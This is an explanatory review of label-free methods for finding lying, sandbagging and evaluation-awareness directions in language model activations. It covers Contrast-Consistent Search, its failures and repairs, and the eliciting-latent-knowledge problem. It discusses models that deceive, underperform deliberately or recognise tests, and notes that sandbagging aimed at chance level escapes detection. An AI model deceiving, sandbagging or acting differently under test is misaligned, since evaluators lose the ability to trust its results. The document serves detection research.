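# Finding deception-related directions in language models without labelled examples of deception

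## What is a deception-related direction, and why search without labelled examples?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Before each token it computes long lists of numbers, and some patterns in those numbers correlate with things a person could name, such as the language of the text or the mood of a film review. A deception-related direction is a pattern that tracks lying, deliberate underperformance on a test, or recognition that a test is under way. Researchers look for such directions because a model's text can mislead them. For example, a developer who reads only the answers cannot tell a model that lacks a dangerous skill from one that has the skill and hides it.

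The usual way to find a pattern is to collect examples, label each one as a case or a non-case, and train a classifier on the labels. Deception is hard to label because nobody can observe what a model believes or intends, and there are few confirmed cases. Several research groups have therefore tried label-free methods, which use no examples labelled as real cases of a model deceiving, underperforming on purpose or recognising a test. These methods still depend on other human choices, some of which provide much of the information that labels would.

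### Activations, directions and scores

Current language models pass text through a stack of layers. At each token position the model keeps a running vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. This vector usually contains several thousand numbers, according to *J-Space*, Hugging Face's explainer on reading models' internals. An activation is the list of numbers that the model holds at one layer while processing one token. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of the concepts a model could put into words, reports that the vector starts out encoding little more than the current token, and that the layers gradually add information the model has inferred. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by a fixed table, the unembedding matrix, to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. Searches for deception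 mostly look at activations from the middle layers.

An activation with several thousand numbers is a point in a space with several thousand dimensions. A direction is an arrow of length one in that space, and projecting an activation onto it gives a single score. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic small, that a model had activations of only three numbers. Researchers average the activations from statements on which they told the model to lie and get (2, 5, 1). The average from honest statements is (2, 1, −2). Subtracting the honest average from the lying one gives (0, 4, 3), the difference in means, and dividing by its length, which is 5, gives the direction *d* = (0, 0.8, 0.6). A new activation *h* = (7, 2, 1) then scores

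*d* · *h* = (0 × 7) + (0.8 × 2) + (0.6 × 1) = 2.2.

The lying average scores 4.6 and the honest average −0.4, so the halfway mark is 2.1 and the new activation is barely on the lying side. Its largest number, the 7, does not affect the score because the two groups did not differ there. Any difference between the groups does affect it, whether or not it has to do with lying. If the lying statements were all about money and the honest ones were not, *d* would be partly a money direction.

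A linear probe learns its weights instead of subtracting averages. The most common form, logistic regression, computes a weighted sum of the activation's numbers, adds a constant, and converts the result into a probability between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the weights to bring the probabilities closer to the labels.

Researchers usually grade a detector by its AUC, the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one. If three lies score 4.1, 2.2 and 0.5 and two honest statements score 1.0 and −0.4, the lie scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5. The AUC is convenient for comparing methods because it doesn't require a threshold, but it can overstate how well a monitor will work in practice, since a monitor needs a threshold to decide when to raise an alarm.

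A high AUC shows that a direction carries information about the label, but not that the model uses that information. Researchers usually test this by steering, which means adding the direction to the activations, or removing it, and checking whether the model's behaviour changes. In the toy case, adding 2*d* turns *h* into (7, 3.6, 2.2) and raises its score to 4.2, while subtracting 2.2*d* brings the score to zero. Steering needs a control, because a hard enough push in any direction disturbs a model. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) reports steering a Llama model away from fabricating. Random directions of the same strength turned about 35 percent of the fabricated answers honest, and the real directions turned far more.

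### Lying, error, sandbagging and recognising a test

The most widely accepted definition of lying in philosophy, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), has four parts. The speaker makes a statement, believes it to be false, addresses it to someone, and intends that person to believe it. The statement need not be false. In Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner who believes his comrade is hiding elsewhere tells his interrogators that the comrade is in a cemetery. He has lied, even though the comrade turns out to be there.

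A language model lies when it asserts something it represents as false in order to be believed, and makes an error when it asserts a falsehood it represents as true. Both definitions depend on a notion of belief, which researchers have kept deliberately modest. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), a test of honesty under pressure, defines a model's belief as the answer it gives when nothing pushes it to lie, provided that its answers to related questions agree. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) holds that a system has a belief to the extent that treating it as having one predicts its behaviour. That paper targets strategic deception, a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in order to bring about some outcome, which can involve true statements as well as false ones. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and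 colleagues, 2026) has a simpler target, the knowing falsehood, which is a statement the model believes to be false, whatever its purpose.

Sandbagging is deliberately performing below one's ability on a test. A multiple-choice test can sometimes distinguish it from inability, an idea that *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) borrows from the symptom validity tests of forensic neuropsychology. On 100 questions with four options each, a model that knows nothing gets about 25 right by guessing. A model that gets only 5 right must be recognising the correct answers and avoiding them. This method can't detect a sandbagging model that aims for 25, because its score looks the same as guessing.

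Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, and it is unverbalized when the model never says so. Models can recognise tests much more often than they mention them. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of two Claude models by the UK AI Security Institute. When asked after an interaction, the newer model identified evaluations 45.5 percent of the time, compared with 12.5 percent for its predecessor, but its unprompted remarks about being tested fell from 11.0 to 2.3 percent. Testers worry about evaluation awareness because a model that notices a test can underperform on it or behave better than it would elsewhere, as O'Brien explains in *Evaluation Awareness*.

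These definitions matter most for cases that look alike from outside. For example, a model that gives the wrong date for a treaty because it learned the wrong date is making a sincere mistake. A direction that tracks factual error will give that answer a high score, but a lie detector should not. A better-informed model can also look more honest just because it is right more often. Across 27 models, Ren and colleagues found that training compute correlated positively with accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.87) but negatively with honesty (−0.60).

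It is harder to judge whether a model is lying when it plays a role. One MASK prompt casts the model as a guard at a secret facility under the White House and has the President ask whether there was a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that all was secure and added stage directions about its posture and gaze. MASK's rule counts this response as dishonest. Smith and colleagues doubt that it is, because the model seems to have treated the prompt as fiction, and under the traditional definition of lying, an actor who says a false line to an audience that knows it is watching a play does not lie. Whether the model lied therefore depends on whether it took the scene as real, and the transcript contains only hints about that.

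Honest text can also be about deception, as in an accurate summary of an embezzlement trial. In Apollo Research's *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), the researchers suspected that their probe partly detected deception as a topic, because it gave much lower scores to ordinary replies that had nothing to do with deception. The probe also gave high scores to honest confessions of earlier deceit.

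Finally, a model may recognise a benchmark question and still answer it exactly as it would for any user. This model is aware of the evaluation but is neither lying nor sandbagging. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Nayan and colleagues that recognising a test, acting on that recognition and controlling it vary independently. A high score on an evaluation-awareness direction is therefore a reason to doubt the test result, but it is not by itself evidence of deceit.

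### Why labelled examples are scarce

Labelling a statement as a lie requires knowing what the model believed and what it was trying to do, but a transcript records only what it wrote. Hollinsworth and colleagues demonstrate the problem with two model organisms, which are models that researchers train to have a known property. Both models deny having a particular hidden goal, but only one has it, so the same denial is a lie from one model and honest from the other. The researchers could label the denials correctly because they knew how each model was made, but someone with only the text could not.

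Outside such constructions, evidence of what the model believes has to come from elsewhere. Hollinsworth and colleagues accept three kinds: the conversation plainly states the fact, the model's answer changes when they remove an incentive to lie, or the model could not have done well in training without learning the fact. Nearly all of their 163,016 training transcripts use facts that are either stated in the conversation or so well known that any competent model has them, because these labels hold for every model and don't require questioning it. Labelling takes more work in the cases that most need a detector, where only the model "knows" the fact.

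MASK also works by taking away the incentive to lie. It asks each model about a fact three times in neutral terms, adds two indirect questions when the answer is yes or no, and compares the result with what the model says under pressure. It doesn't check intent separately, because its designers wrote intent into the scenarios. Smith and colleagues raise the further difficulty that a prompt can change a belief it was meant to leave unchanged. They told Gemini, a Google model, that it was Qwen, an Alibaba model. Gemini kept to this under ordinary questioning and dropped it mainly when they confronted it with strong evidence or used prompts close to jailbreaks. They concluded that the instruction had probably changed what Gemini believed about itself, in which case "I am Qwen" was sincere. Further questioning does little to distinguish a changed belief from a lie, since a model that is keeping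 up a lie will lie in answer to those questions too.

Intent is also hard to label. Researchers have trained a model to give wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice. Smith and colleagues think this model is more likely to be carrying out a trained response than trying to make Alice believe something false. They compare such behaviour to an opossum playing dead rather than a poker player bluffing. A detector that works on trained responses may not work on intentional deception. Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a stated plan to mislead is about the best basis for a label available. But if researchers label data by these statements alone, they will mark deception as honest whenever the model doesn't state its plan, and detecting such unstated deception is the main reason for looking inside the model.

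Evaluation awareness is also hard to label. Asking the model whether it noticed the test changes the input, so its reply is about a different conversation. Donnelly and colleagues point out that the origin of a prompt doesn't settle the label either, because real users sometimes probe a chatbot with jailbreaks, and a model may treat a benchmark item as an everyday request.

Real cases of deception are also rare, so researchers create artificial ones. *AgentDecept* (2026), a study of AI agents that use tools under pressure, had too few real examples of concealment and equivocation for training, so it used another model to write deceptive and honest dialogues from 12 templates. Luikham planned to study distortion alongside fabrication and omission, but dropped distortion because the model rarely produced it unprompted. The easiest remedy is to tell a model to lie. Sandbagging research began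 this way. According to *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), the paper that coined the term used a system prompt instructing the model to answer dangerous questions incorrectly.

However, instructed lies may differ from chosen ones. Luikham computed a direction for each in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and measured the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The cosine was 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission when the directions were computed from the tokens of the model's replies, where chance would give about 0.01. It was close to zero when they were computed from the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. So the two kinds of lie overlap only in part, and the amount of overlap depends on which tokens are used. This evidence comes from one model, with scenarios that another model wrote.

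A more careful remedy is to give models an incentive to deceive and label their responses using the facts of the situation. Merrill and Srivastava (2026), in *The Point of No Return*, did this in five settings without telling the models to deceive. The settings included a card game, a used-car sale and a maze in which a guide earns money for every instruction. The label is very reliable in the card game, because the player sees its own cards and announces others. In the maze, any recommended move off the shortest path counts as deceptive, even if the guide simply misread the map. For sandbagging, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, trained models to underperform unless a password appears in the prompt. Performance with the password proves that a model has the ability, but not that it underperforms strategically without it, and the researchers call their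 models an imperfect proxy for strategic underperformance.

A probe trained on any of these collections learns whatever separates the labelled groups, which may be obedience, fictional tone or a trigger word. Label-free methods are appealing because they start from some other property that the desired direction should have. In an early and influential version of this argument, *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) argued that human labels fail where humans cannot judge an answer, but that truth has a logical structure one can test for without knowing any answers.

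### Where human choice remains

Even when a method uses no labels, people still choose its data. Burns and colleagues train on pairs that give one question two opposite answers, and never show their method which answer is right. But they wrote the prompts and balanced the data sets so that each answer was right equally often, which requires knowing the answers. *Rift* (2026), which describes its pipeline for finding a model's lies as unsupervised, selects its data more heavily. Its test on natural deception told models to lie as part of a role-play and kept only the 18 out of 30 facts that a model answered correctly when asked plainly and incorrectly in character. This filter removes the unclear cases and separates the lies from the honest answers before the method runs, so the method has to find a division that was built into the data.

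Methods that start from words require researchers to choose those words. Donnelly and colleagues score activations against hand-made lists of tokens that suggest evaluation, deployment or neither, and a different list would give a different detector. Researchers also have to choose which layers to use. For every probe in their comparison, including those built only from contrasting prompts, Donnelly and colleagues chose the layer at which the probe best matched an AI judge's verdicts on held-out transcripts. For the word-based readouts, they averaged over a range of layers fixed in advance, which is safer.

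A method can find an axis that splits statements into two groups without indicating which group is true, and this ambiguity in sign is easy to overlook. In their evaluations, Burns and colleagues tried both assignments and reported the better accuracy. They also describe a way to choose the assignment without labels, in principle. Reporting the better of the two means that a detector with 40 percent accuracy is recorded as having 60 percent, and no detector can score below 50 percent.

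Even a direction found without labels needs some labelled examples when it is used to flag lies. On their matched denials, Hollinsworth and colleagues report an AUC of 0.995, and at a fixed threshold their probe caught 94 percent of the lies and flagged 3 percent of the honest denials. Those are strong figures, but if one statement in a thousand were a lie, the same rates would yield about thirty false alarms for each lie caught. Moving the threshold sensibly requires some statements already known to be lies or honest.

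Selecting the best result after testing is the least visible of these choices. Donnelly and colleagues tested 22 word-based readouts at 11 points in each transcript, giving 242 scores. With 70 positive and 70 negative cases, the AUC of a detector that guesses at random typically differs from 0.5 by about 0.05. The best of 242 independent guessers would reach roughly 0.64. Scores from real readouts are correlated, so the inflation is smaller, but a researcher who reports only the best score has still used the test labels to select it.

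Using an AI grader leaves the same problems in place, because its labels depend on a person's definition and also contain the grader's own mistakes. The rubric in *Value Leakage* (2026) has a model rate evaluation awareness from 1 to 7, counts remarks about a "simulated environment", and tells the grader to err on the side of flagging. These choices are reasonable, but different ones would change the ratings. Luikham's grader agreed with a human on 85 percent of fabrication ratings and 82 percent of omission ratings. Some of the disagreement arose because the grader marked answers as omissions merely for leaving out details the user had not needed.

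Label-free methods differ mainly in what they use instead of labels. This can be a logical rule, an instruction, the model's own vocabulary, the way unlabelled activations group together, or the effect of disturbing the model. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) trains one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and a second copy to rebuild the activation from that description. Training relies on how well the rebuilt activation matches the original, rather than on a labelled correct answer. The description can still be wrong, and someone has to decide whether a phrase in it means that the model suspects it is being tested.

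| Method family | What it does | What it uses in place of labels | What people still choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer pairs | Joins each question to two opposite answers | The rule that exactly one of the answers is true | Questions, wording, sign |
| Instruction pairs | Compares activations under opposite instructions, such as to be honest or to deceive | The instruction | Wording, layer, and the assumption that the model complies |
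| Word seeds | Takes the directions that belong to chosen vocabulary tokens | The model's own link between activations and words | Words, layers |
| Clustering | Sorts unmarked activations into groups | Closeness in activation space | Inputs, number of groups, the name given to each group |
| Learned descriptions | Turns activations into text | How well the text allows the activation to be rebuilt | How to read the text |
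| Perturbation search | Disturbs the model's internals and watches its behaviour | The size or kind of the change | Which behaviour to watch, how hard to push |

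## Can logical consistency reveal what a model believes?

Exactly one of two opposite answers is true. Burns and colleagues argued that few features inside a model other than truth would follow this rule, so searching for a direction that does should find truth. They called this method Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS). CCS looks for what the model takes to be true, so even a perfect result would need a further step to expose a lie.

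### How Contrast-Consistent Search works

The researchers start with a list of yes-no questions and write each one twice, once with each answer. "Are cats mammals?" becomes "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". They run both texts through the model and record the activation at the last token of each.

The two activations differ because one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and also because one text is true and the other false. To remove the first difference and keep the second, the researchers normalise the activations: they subtract the average of all the Yes activations from each Yes activation, and do the same for the No activations. Suppose each activation were two numbers, the first representing the ending and the second the truth. The cats pair might be (5, 1) for Yes and (−5, −1) for No. For "Are sharks mammals?", where No is right, the pair would be (5, −1) and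 (−5, 1). The Yes average is (5, 0) and the No average is (−5, 0). Subtracting these averages removes the ending, leaving (0, 1) and (0, −1) for cats and (0, −1) and (0, 1) for sharks. This works because Yes and No are each right half the time. If the right answer were always Yes, the subtraction would remove truth as well.

A linear probe then turns each normalised activation into a number between 0 and 1. Call the number for the Yes text p⁺ and the number for the No text p⁻. Training adjusts the probe to reduce a penalty, the loss, averaged over all the pairs:

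loss = (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is the consistency loss, which is zero when the two numbers add up to one. A probe could achieve that by giving 0.5 to everything, so the second term, the confidence loss, penalises the probe unless at least one of the numbers is close to zero.

A probe that gives 0.9 to "Are cats mammals? Yes" and 0.15 to "Are cats mammals? No" has a consistency loss of (0.9 − 0.85)² = 0.0025 and a confidence loss of 0.15² = 0.0225, for a total of 0.025. An undecided probe that gives 0.5 to both has no consistency loss but a confidence loss of 0.25, so its total loss is ten times as high. A probe that rates both answers as almost certainly false, at 0.02 each, has almost no confidence loss but a consistency loss of about 0.92.

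To answer a question, the researchers average p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which gives 0.875 here, and read anything above 0.5 as Yes. Reversing every verdict leaves the loss the same or nearly the same, so something other than the loss has to determine the sign of the direction.

### What the original experiments found

In 2022, Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six language models and ten data sets, which covered film reviews, news topics, story endings, reading comprehension and everyday physical reasoning. They left one model out of the averages because it had been trained on nine of the ten data sets. Across the other five, CCS answered 71.2 percent of questions correctly. The models' own outputs, corrected for a bias towards one answer, were right 67.2 percent of the time, and a probe trained on the correct labels reached 83.7 percent. CCS did worse on GPT-J, the only one of the six with the decoder-only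 design now standard for chatbots, where it scored 61.7 percent.

In the experiment closest to deception, the researchers put a series of wrongly answered questions before the real one, hoping the model would imitate the mistakes. Most of the models were unaffected, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA's outputs fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model rose from 82.1 to 83.8 percent. This suggests that the model's activations still distinguished right answers from wrong ones in some cases where its outputs were wrong. However, a series of correctly answered questions had much the same effect, so the prefix may have hurt the model's answers because it was unfamiliar. The researchers also found that a direction trained on one data set often worked on others. For example, one trained on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8 percent across data sets, which makes it unlikely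 that CCS was only picking up a quirk of each.

A simpler variant with no consistency loss did almost as well, scoring 70.1 percent. It subtracts one normalised activation from the other in each pair and takes the top principal component of the differences, the direction along which they vary most. Burns and colleagues took this as a sign that truth is a prominent feature inside models and easy to find. The result could also mean that the method finds whatever is prominent, and that truth happened to be prominent in these data sets.

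### Features unrelated to truth can satisfy the loss

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that the CCS loss does not single out truth. For example, a probe could give 1 to the Yes text and 0 to the No text when the question has an even number of letters, and the reverse when the number is odd. Its two outputs always add up to one, and one of them is always zero, so its loss is zero, the lowest possible, even though it carries no information about the answers. Any other way of dividing the questions into two groups also gives a probe with zero loss.

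The outputs of a real probe never quite reach 0 or 1, so suppose the letter-counting probe gives 0.95 and 0.05. Its consistency loss is zero and its confidence loss is 0.05² = 0.0025. The truth probe in the earlier example had a loss of 0.025. If these were the only two candidates, training would select the letter-counting probe, because its loss is a tenth as large.

A second theorem covers imperfect probes. It shows that, with a corrected confidence loss, for any probe there is another with the same loss and any chosen set of verdicts. The new probe replaces each output *p* with 1 − *p* on the questions where its verdict should differ. For example, the pair 0.9 and 0.15 becomes 0.1 and 0.85. The sum goes from 0.05 above 1 to 0.05 below it, so the consistency loss does not change. The original confidence loss falls from 0.0225 to 0.01 because it rewards outputs near 0 but not outputs near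 1, which Farquhar and colleagues regard as an unmotivated bias. Their corrected version counts closeness to either 0 or 1 and gives 0.01 for both pairs.

The theorems show that such probes exist, but not that any of them is linear or that training would find one. Whether training finds one depends on what the model represents most prominently, so this has to be tested by experiment.

The team's main experiments used Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, and film reviews to classify as positive or negative. In one experiment they added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the end of the rest. CCS had classified the reviews well on the ordinary prompts, but with the extra words its accuracy fell to 50 percent. Many of the probes, which differed only in their random starting points, instead sorted the prompts perfectly by the added word. The principal-component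 variant also picked up the added words.

Real data rarely contain anything so crude. So the next experiment added a character, Alice, described in the prompt as an expert at judging reviews. Each prompt included Alice's opinion of the review, positive or negative, chosen at random. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion rather than the sentiment of the review. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the direction may only record whether the word at the end of the prompt matches the word in Alice's opinion, rather than represent what Alice believes.

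In a third experiment, Alice never stated an opinion on the item. The prompt showed her classifying texts by topic, correctly except when the topic was a company, and explained that she got those wrong on purpose because she disliked capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer, though they remained accurate on other topics. The simpler methods mostly kept giving the right answer. This is the most interesting of the three results because matching words cannot explain it, but it is also the least certain. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce it on three other models in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, but ordinary CCS was highly accurate on them.

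CCS can also fail without a planted distractor. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested it on LLaMA 30b with simple factual sentences and their negations, such as "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat". The probes reached very low losses, between 0.003 and 0.013, but were only 50 to 57 percent accurate, in effect no better than guessing. At the last layer, the probe's average output was 0.968 for sentences without a negation and 0.035 for sentences with one. It had learned to separate sentences by whether they contained "not", a difference that normalisation was supposed to remove.

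The philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann also explain why more logical constraints would not be enough to identify what a model believes. A statement either has the property "true and commonly believed" or lacks it, so the probabilities of these two cases add up to one, just as they do for truth. The same goes for "true or asserted in textbooks". A fuller set of probability rules would exclude some of these alternatives to truth, but many would remain, because coherence constrains how the probabilities fit together without determining what they refer to.

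### Attempts to repair the method

Laurito and colleagues try to remove distractors before the data reach the probe. They explain that "Banana" can mislead CCS because a model may also represent combinations of features, even though the word itself appears in both texts of a pair and should cancel when the probe compares them. The earlier toy model can illustrate this with a third number, which is 3 for "Yes" with "Banana" and for "No" with "Shed", and −3 for the other two combinations. This number averages zero over all the Yes texts, so normalisation leaves it unchanged. Within each pair it takes opposite values, as truth does, and it is three times as large.

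Their remedy, cluster normalisation, averages the two activations in each pair. One text is true and the other false, so truth cancels in the average, but the record of the word remains. An algorithm then groups similar averages together, which separates the Banana pairs from the Shed pairs, and the researchers normalise each group separately. Among the Banana pairs, every Yes text has a 3 in the third place, so the group's average is 3 and subtracting it leaves zero. On the model Mistral-7B, with random words added to the prompts, cluster normalisation raised the accuracy of CCS from 53 to 77 percent and that of the principal-component variant from 51 to 81 percent. A probe trained on labelled examples reached 94 percent.

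This is an improvement against one type of distractor, but only where the distractor is prominent enough in the averages to form groups. Laurito and colleagues also state that their method does not separate a model's knowledge from knowledge it is simulating. Alice's hidden dislike of companies would be a harder case than "Banana", and they could not reproduce it.

Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023) showed in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* that the final CCS classification depends only on the difference between the two activations in a pair, projected onto the direction. They advise against reading the outputs as probabilities. In UnifiedQA, outputs from the first half of the network (the encoder) looked far more confident than those from the second half (the decoder), but the encoder probe was right 52.3 percent of the time and the decoder probe 97.8 percent.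 The confidence loss helps to explain this, since it pushes outputs towards the extremes however uncertain the model is.

Fry and colleagues replaced the CCS loss with one that rewards a large distance between the two texts of a pair and penalises variation in their midpoint. Averaged over four sets of activations and five data sets, the new loss scored 75.6 percent, against 71.1 percent for CCS. But they used labels to choose the setting that balances its two aims. The principal component scored 73.1 percent without labels, and random directions scored 63.9 percent, partly because the evaluation picks the better sign. Still, most of the gain from 50 to 71 percent seems to come from the paired data, and Fry and colleagues conclude that the pairs account for the success of CCS more than the particular loss does.

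Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, trained probes on each term of the CCS loss separately. On five data sets where CCS did well, probes trained with only the confidence loss scored between 81 and 100 percent. Those trained with only the consistency loss, which expresses the rule about negation, scored between 60 and 70 percent. A probe can satisfy the consistency loss by using a direction along which little varies. Scores of 0.01 and −0.01 cancel just as 5 and −5 do, but they barely separate the two statements in a pair. The confidence loss pulls the probe towards directions with a lot of variation, which are often the ones that separate the pairs. It does this even when another feature is more prominent than the one of interest.

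They therefore propose measuring consistency relative to the variation along the direction. This turns the search into an eigenproblem, a standard calculation in linear algebra with an exact solution, so the result no longer depends on a random starting point. Accuracy is about the same as with CCS. On Llama-2-7b, the accuracy of CCS ranged from 100 percent on simple comparisons to 54 percent on a data set about whether one sentence follows from another, and on several data sets it varied widely between runs. The calculation also produces numbers that indicate how many features the pairs differ in. CCS was unreliable on the data sets whose pairs did not isolate a single feature, so a researcher can use these numbers, without any labels, as a warning that CCS may be unreliable. They do not identify which of the features is truth.

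In the most recent of these studies, *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026) asked instead whether CCS probes separate harmful statements from safe ones, and whether they do so consistently when a statement is reversed. They tested 16 models with 110 million to 9 billion parameters. One of their pairs contrasts "Women are too emotional to lead" with "Women are effective leaders in many fields". Each statement appears once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", so every pair produces four scores.

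Sadiekh and colleagues use these scores to calculate a contradiction index, which is high when the probe accepts both statements or rejects both. If the probe gives 0.92 to the safe statement with "Yes" and 0.14 to the harmful one with "Yes", and gives 0.08 and 0.86 to the corresponding "No" versions, the index is (0.92 × 0.14) + (0.08 × 0.86), or about 0.20. If the two "Yes" scores were 0.85 and 0.88, the index would be about 0.77. A second measure, polar consistency, compares the scores for agreeing with the safe statement and rejecting the harmful one, which should be similar. As a control, they replaced the word "not" with the meaningless string "ttt".

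In models with at least 2 billion parameters, 28 percent of layers separated harmful from safe statements with 75 percent accuracy or better, compared with 1.6 percent of layers in smaller models. Models with instruction training contradicted themselves less. Rewording the statements changed polar consistency by 0.03 and the contradiction index by 0.07 in the larger models, whereas replacing "not" changed them by 0.27 and 0.32.

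The control is good evidence that these probes, unlike Levinstein and Herrmann's, respond to the meaning of "not". But the researchers selected results for this comparison by accuracy, which requires labels. A direction that separates harmful from safe could also track what is acceptable to say rather than what the model believes, because a model can represent a statement as unacceptable without representing it as false. The study also did not test lying.

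### What the model believes and what a human would think

An older argument explains why better versions of the same idea may still fail. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond. Part of the system predicts what the security camera will show. Suppose a thief swaps the diamond for a fake, or tampers with the camera, so that the picture still looks right. To predict that picture correctly, the system must have some representation of what the thief did. The problem is how to extract this knowledge from the system.

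The obvious approach is to train a second component, a reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?", using situations that humans understand well enough to label. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters this training could produce. The direct translator translates the system's internal representation of the diamond into human terms. The human simulator predicts what a person watching the video would conclude. In every situation that humans judge correctly, the two give the same answers and so have the same training loss. They differ only when the person would be fooled. If the human labels contain mistakes, training will favour the human simulator, because it reproduces them.

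CCS avoids that last problem by not using labels, which was a large part of its appeal. But it still has the main problem, because a person's opinions about a statement and its negation are usually consistent too. Suppose the diamond is a fake and the camera shows it in place. A direction for what the model believes gives 0.05 to "Is the real diamond there? Yes" and 0.95 to the same question answered "No". A direction for what a human would think gives 0.95 and 0.05. Both directions have a loss of 0.0025. They would also agree on ordinary questions, so checking them against known facts would not distinguish them either.

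How serious this problem is depends on how many such directions a model contains. Burns suggested that there might be only a few truth-like features, so researchers could list them and work out which one represents the model's own beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues expect a great many. A model can predict internet text better if it represents what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and each of these sets of beliefs will be roughly coherent. Their experiments show, with the reservations already mentioned, that the search can find a character's opinion instead of the model's. Nobody has counted the features, so both positions are still partly guesses.

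Researchers can use common misconceptions as a limited test, since they know where popular opinion differs from the truth. Farquhar and colleagues tried CCS on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about such misconceptions. It did poorly on Chinchilla with a plain prompt, but accuracy improved when the prompt included instructions to take each question literally and avoid common myths. A researcher who didn't already know the answers couldn't tell which prompt was right, even if the right one does bring out the model's knowledge.

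Context can also change what a direction tracks within a single conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained CCS 100 times on Google's Gemma 3. Seventy of the resulting directions classified at least 90 percent of plain factual questions correctly. They then placed a long conversation before the questions, either about whether the model is conscious or about the spiritual power of chakras. The same 70 directions often scored below chance, even on basic science. Gemma still answered 95 percent of the general factual questions correctly after either conversation, so the CCS directions had stopped tracking facts that the model had not lost.

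Directions trained with labels held up better. They still worked on general facts, but they reversed on the topic of the conversation, scoring false answers as more factual than true ones. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the model's representations shift with the role it is playing. If so, there may be no single fixed direction for "what the model believes", and anyone using a probe would need to check it in the context where they intend to use it.

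Even a direction that predicts the truth perfectly might not be a belief. Levinstein and Herrmann give the example of a person who forecasts share prices by asking an uncle who is always wrong and then predicting the opposite. The forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on what the uncle says, but the uncle believes the opposite and buys shares accordingly. Following the philosopher Harding, they list three conditions for an internal pattern to represent a property: it carries information about the property, the model uses it, and it can misrepresent the property. Accuracy is evidence only for the first condition. Testing the second calls for interventions such as steering. The third creates a problem for any evaluation that counts every departure from the truth as the probe's error, because a belief direction should be wrong wherever the model is wrong.

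### From a belief to a lie

If researchers did have a reliable belief direction, they could look for lies by comparing its scores with what the model asserts. Suppose the model tells a customer that a used car has never been in an accident. Researchers would write the pair "Has this car been in an accident? Yes" and "Has this car been in an accident? No", place each after the documents the model has read, and score both. A high score for Yes would contradict the model's statement. Burns and colleagues had this kind of comparison in mind, and give the example of agents that play Diplomacy, a board game in which players benefit from deceiving each other. The agents' activations might contradict their messages. Burns and colleagues did not test this because they knew of no suitable set of lies.

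The comparison requires a very accurate probe. If a model answered 100 questions correctly and sincerely, a probe with the 71 percent accuracy of the original experiments would contradict about 29 of the answers, and each contradiction would look like a lie. A mismatch can also occur because the user requested a role-play or because the model tends to prefer one answer word. The direction doesn't show whether the model meant to be believed. In tests on models with known beliefs, *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) found that all the activation-based detectors it studied did much worse on models trained to hold hidden beliefs than on models told to lie.

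Some deception involves no false statements. A seller who mentions the car's new tyres and leaves out the accident has said only true things. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) showed that some open models can reliably deceive with statements that mislead without being false. A belief direction would correctly give those statements high scores. An investigator could still ask about the accident directly, but only after suspecting that there had been one. CCS also needs questions with clear opposite answers, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists this requirement among the human choices that remain in the method. The question "Did the seller leave out anything important?" hardly meets it.

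Whether a model is sandbagging depends on its effort and purpose. On a multiple-choice test, a belief direction might show that a model represents B as correct while it answers A. That would be suspicious, but it wouldn't show that the model was trying to lower its score. Many tests of ability don't involve assertions. For example, a deliberately weak computer program is neither true nor false. A model can also do badly on a hard problem by never working out the answer, which leaves no belief for the probe to find. Burns and colleagues say that their method requires a model to be actively evaluating whether the input is true.

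Evaluation awareness is a model's belief about its situation. Scoring the model's answers does not reveal this belief, because a model can recognise a test and still answer truthfully. Researchers could try the pair "Is this a test? Yes" and "Is this a test? No", but this would change the input, just as asking the model directly does. The human-simulator problem also applies, because a direction for what a reader would conclude from the prompt could give the same answers as a direction for what the model has concluded.

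## Do paired instructions isolate deception or test recognition?

In methods based on instruction pairs, researchers tell a model to be honest in one prompt and to deceive in another, then look for the direction that separates the two sets of activations. The instruction provides the label for each example, so researchers don't need to find cases where the model lied. But because the labels only record which instruction the model was given, the direction may represent the instruction rather than deception.

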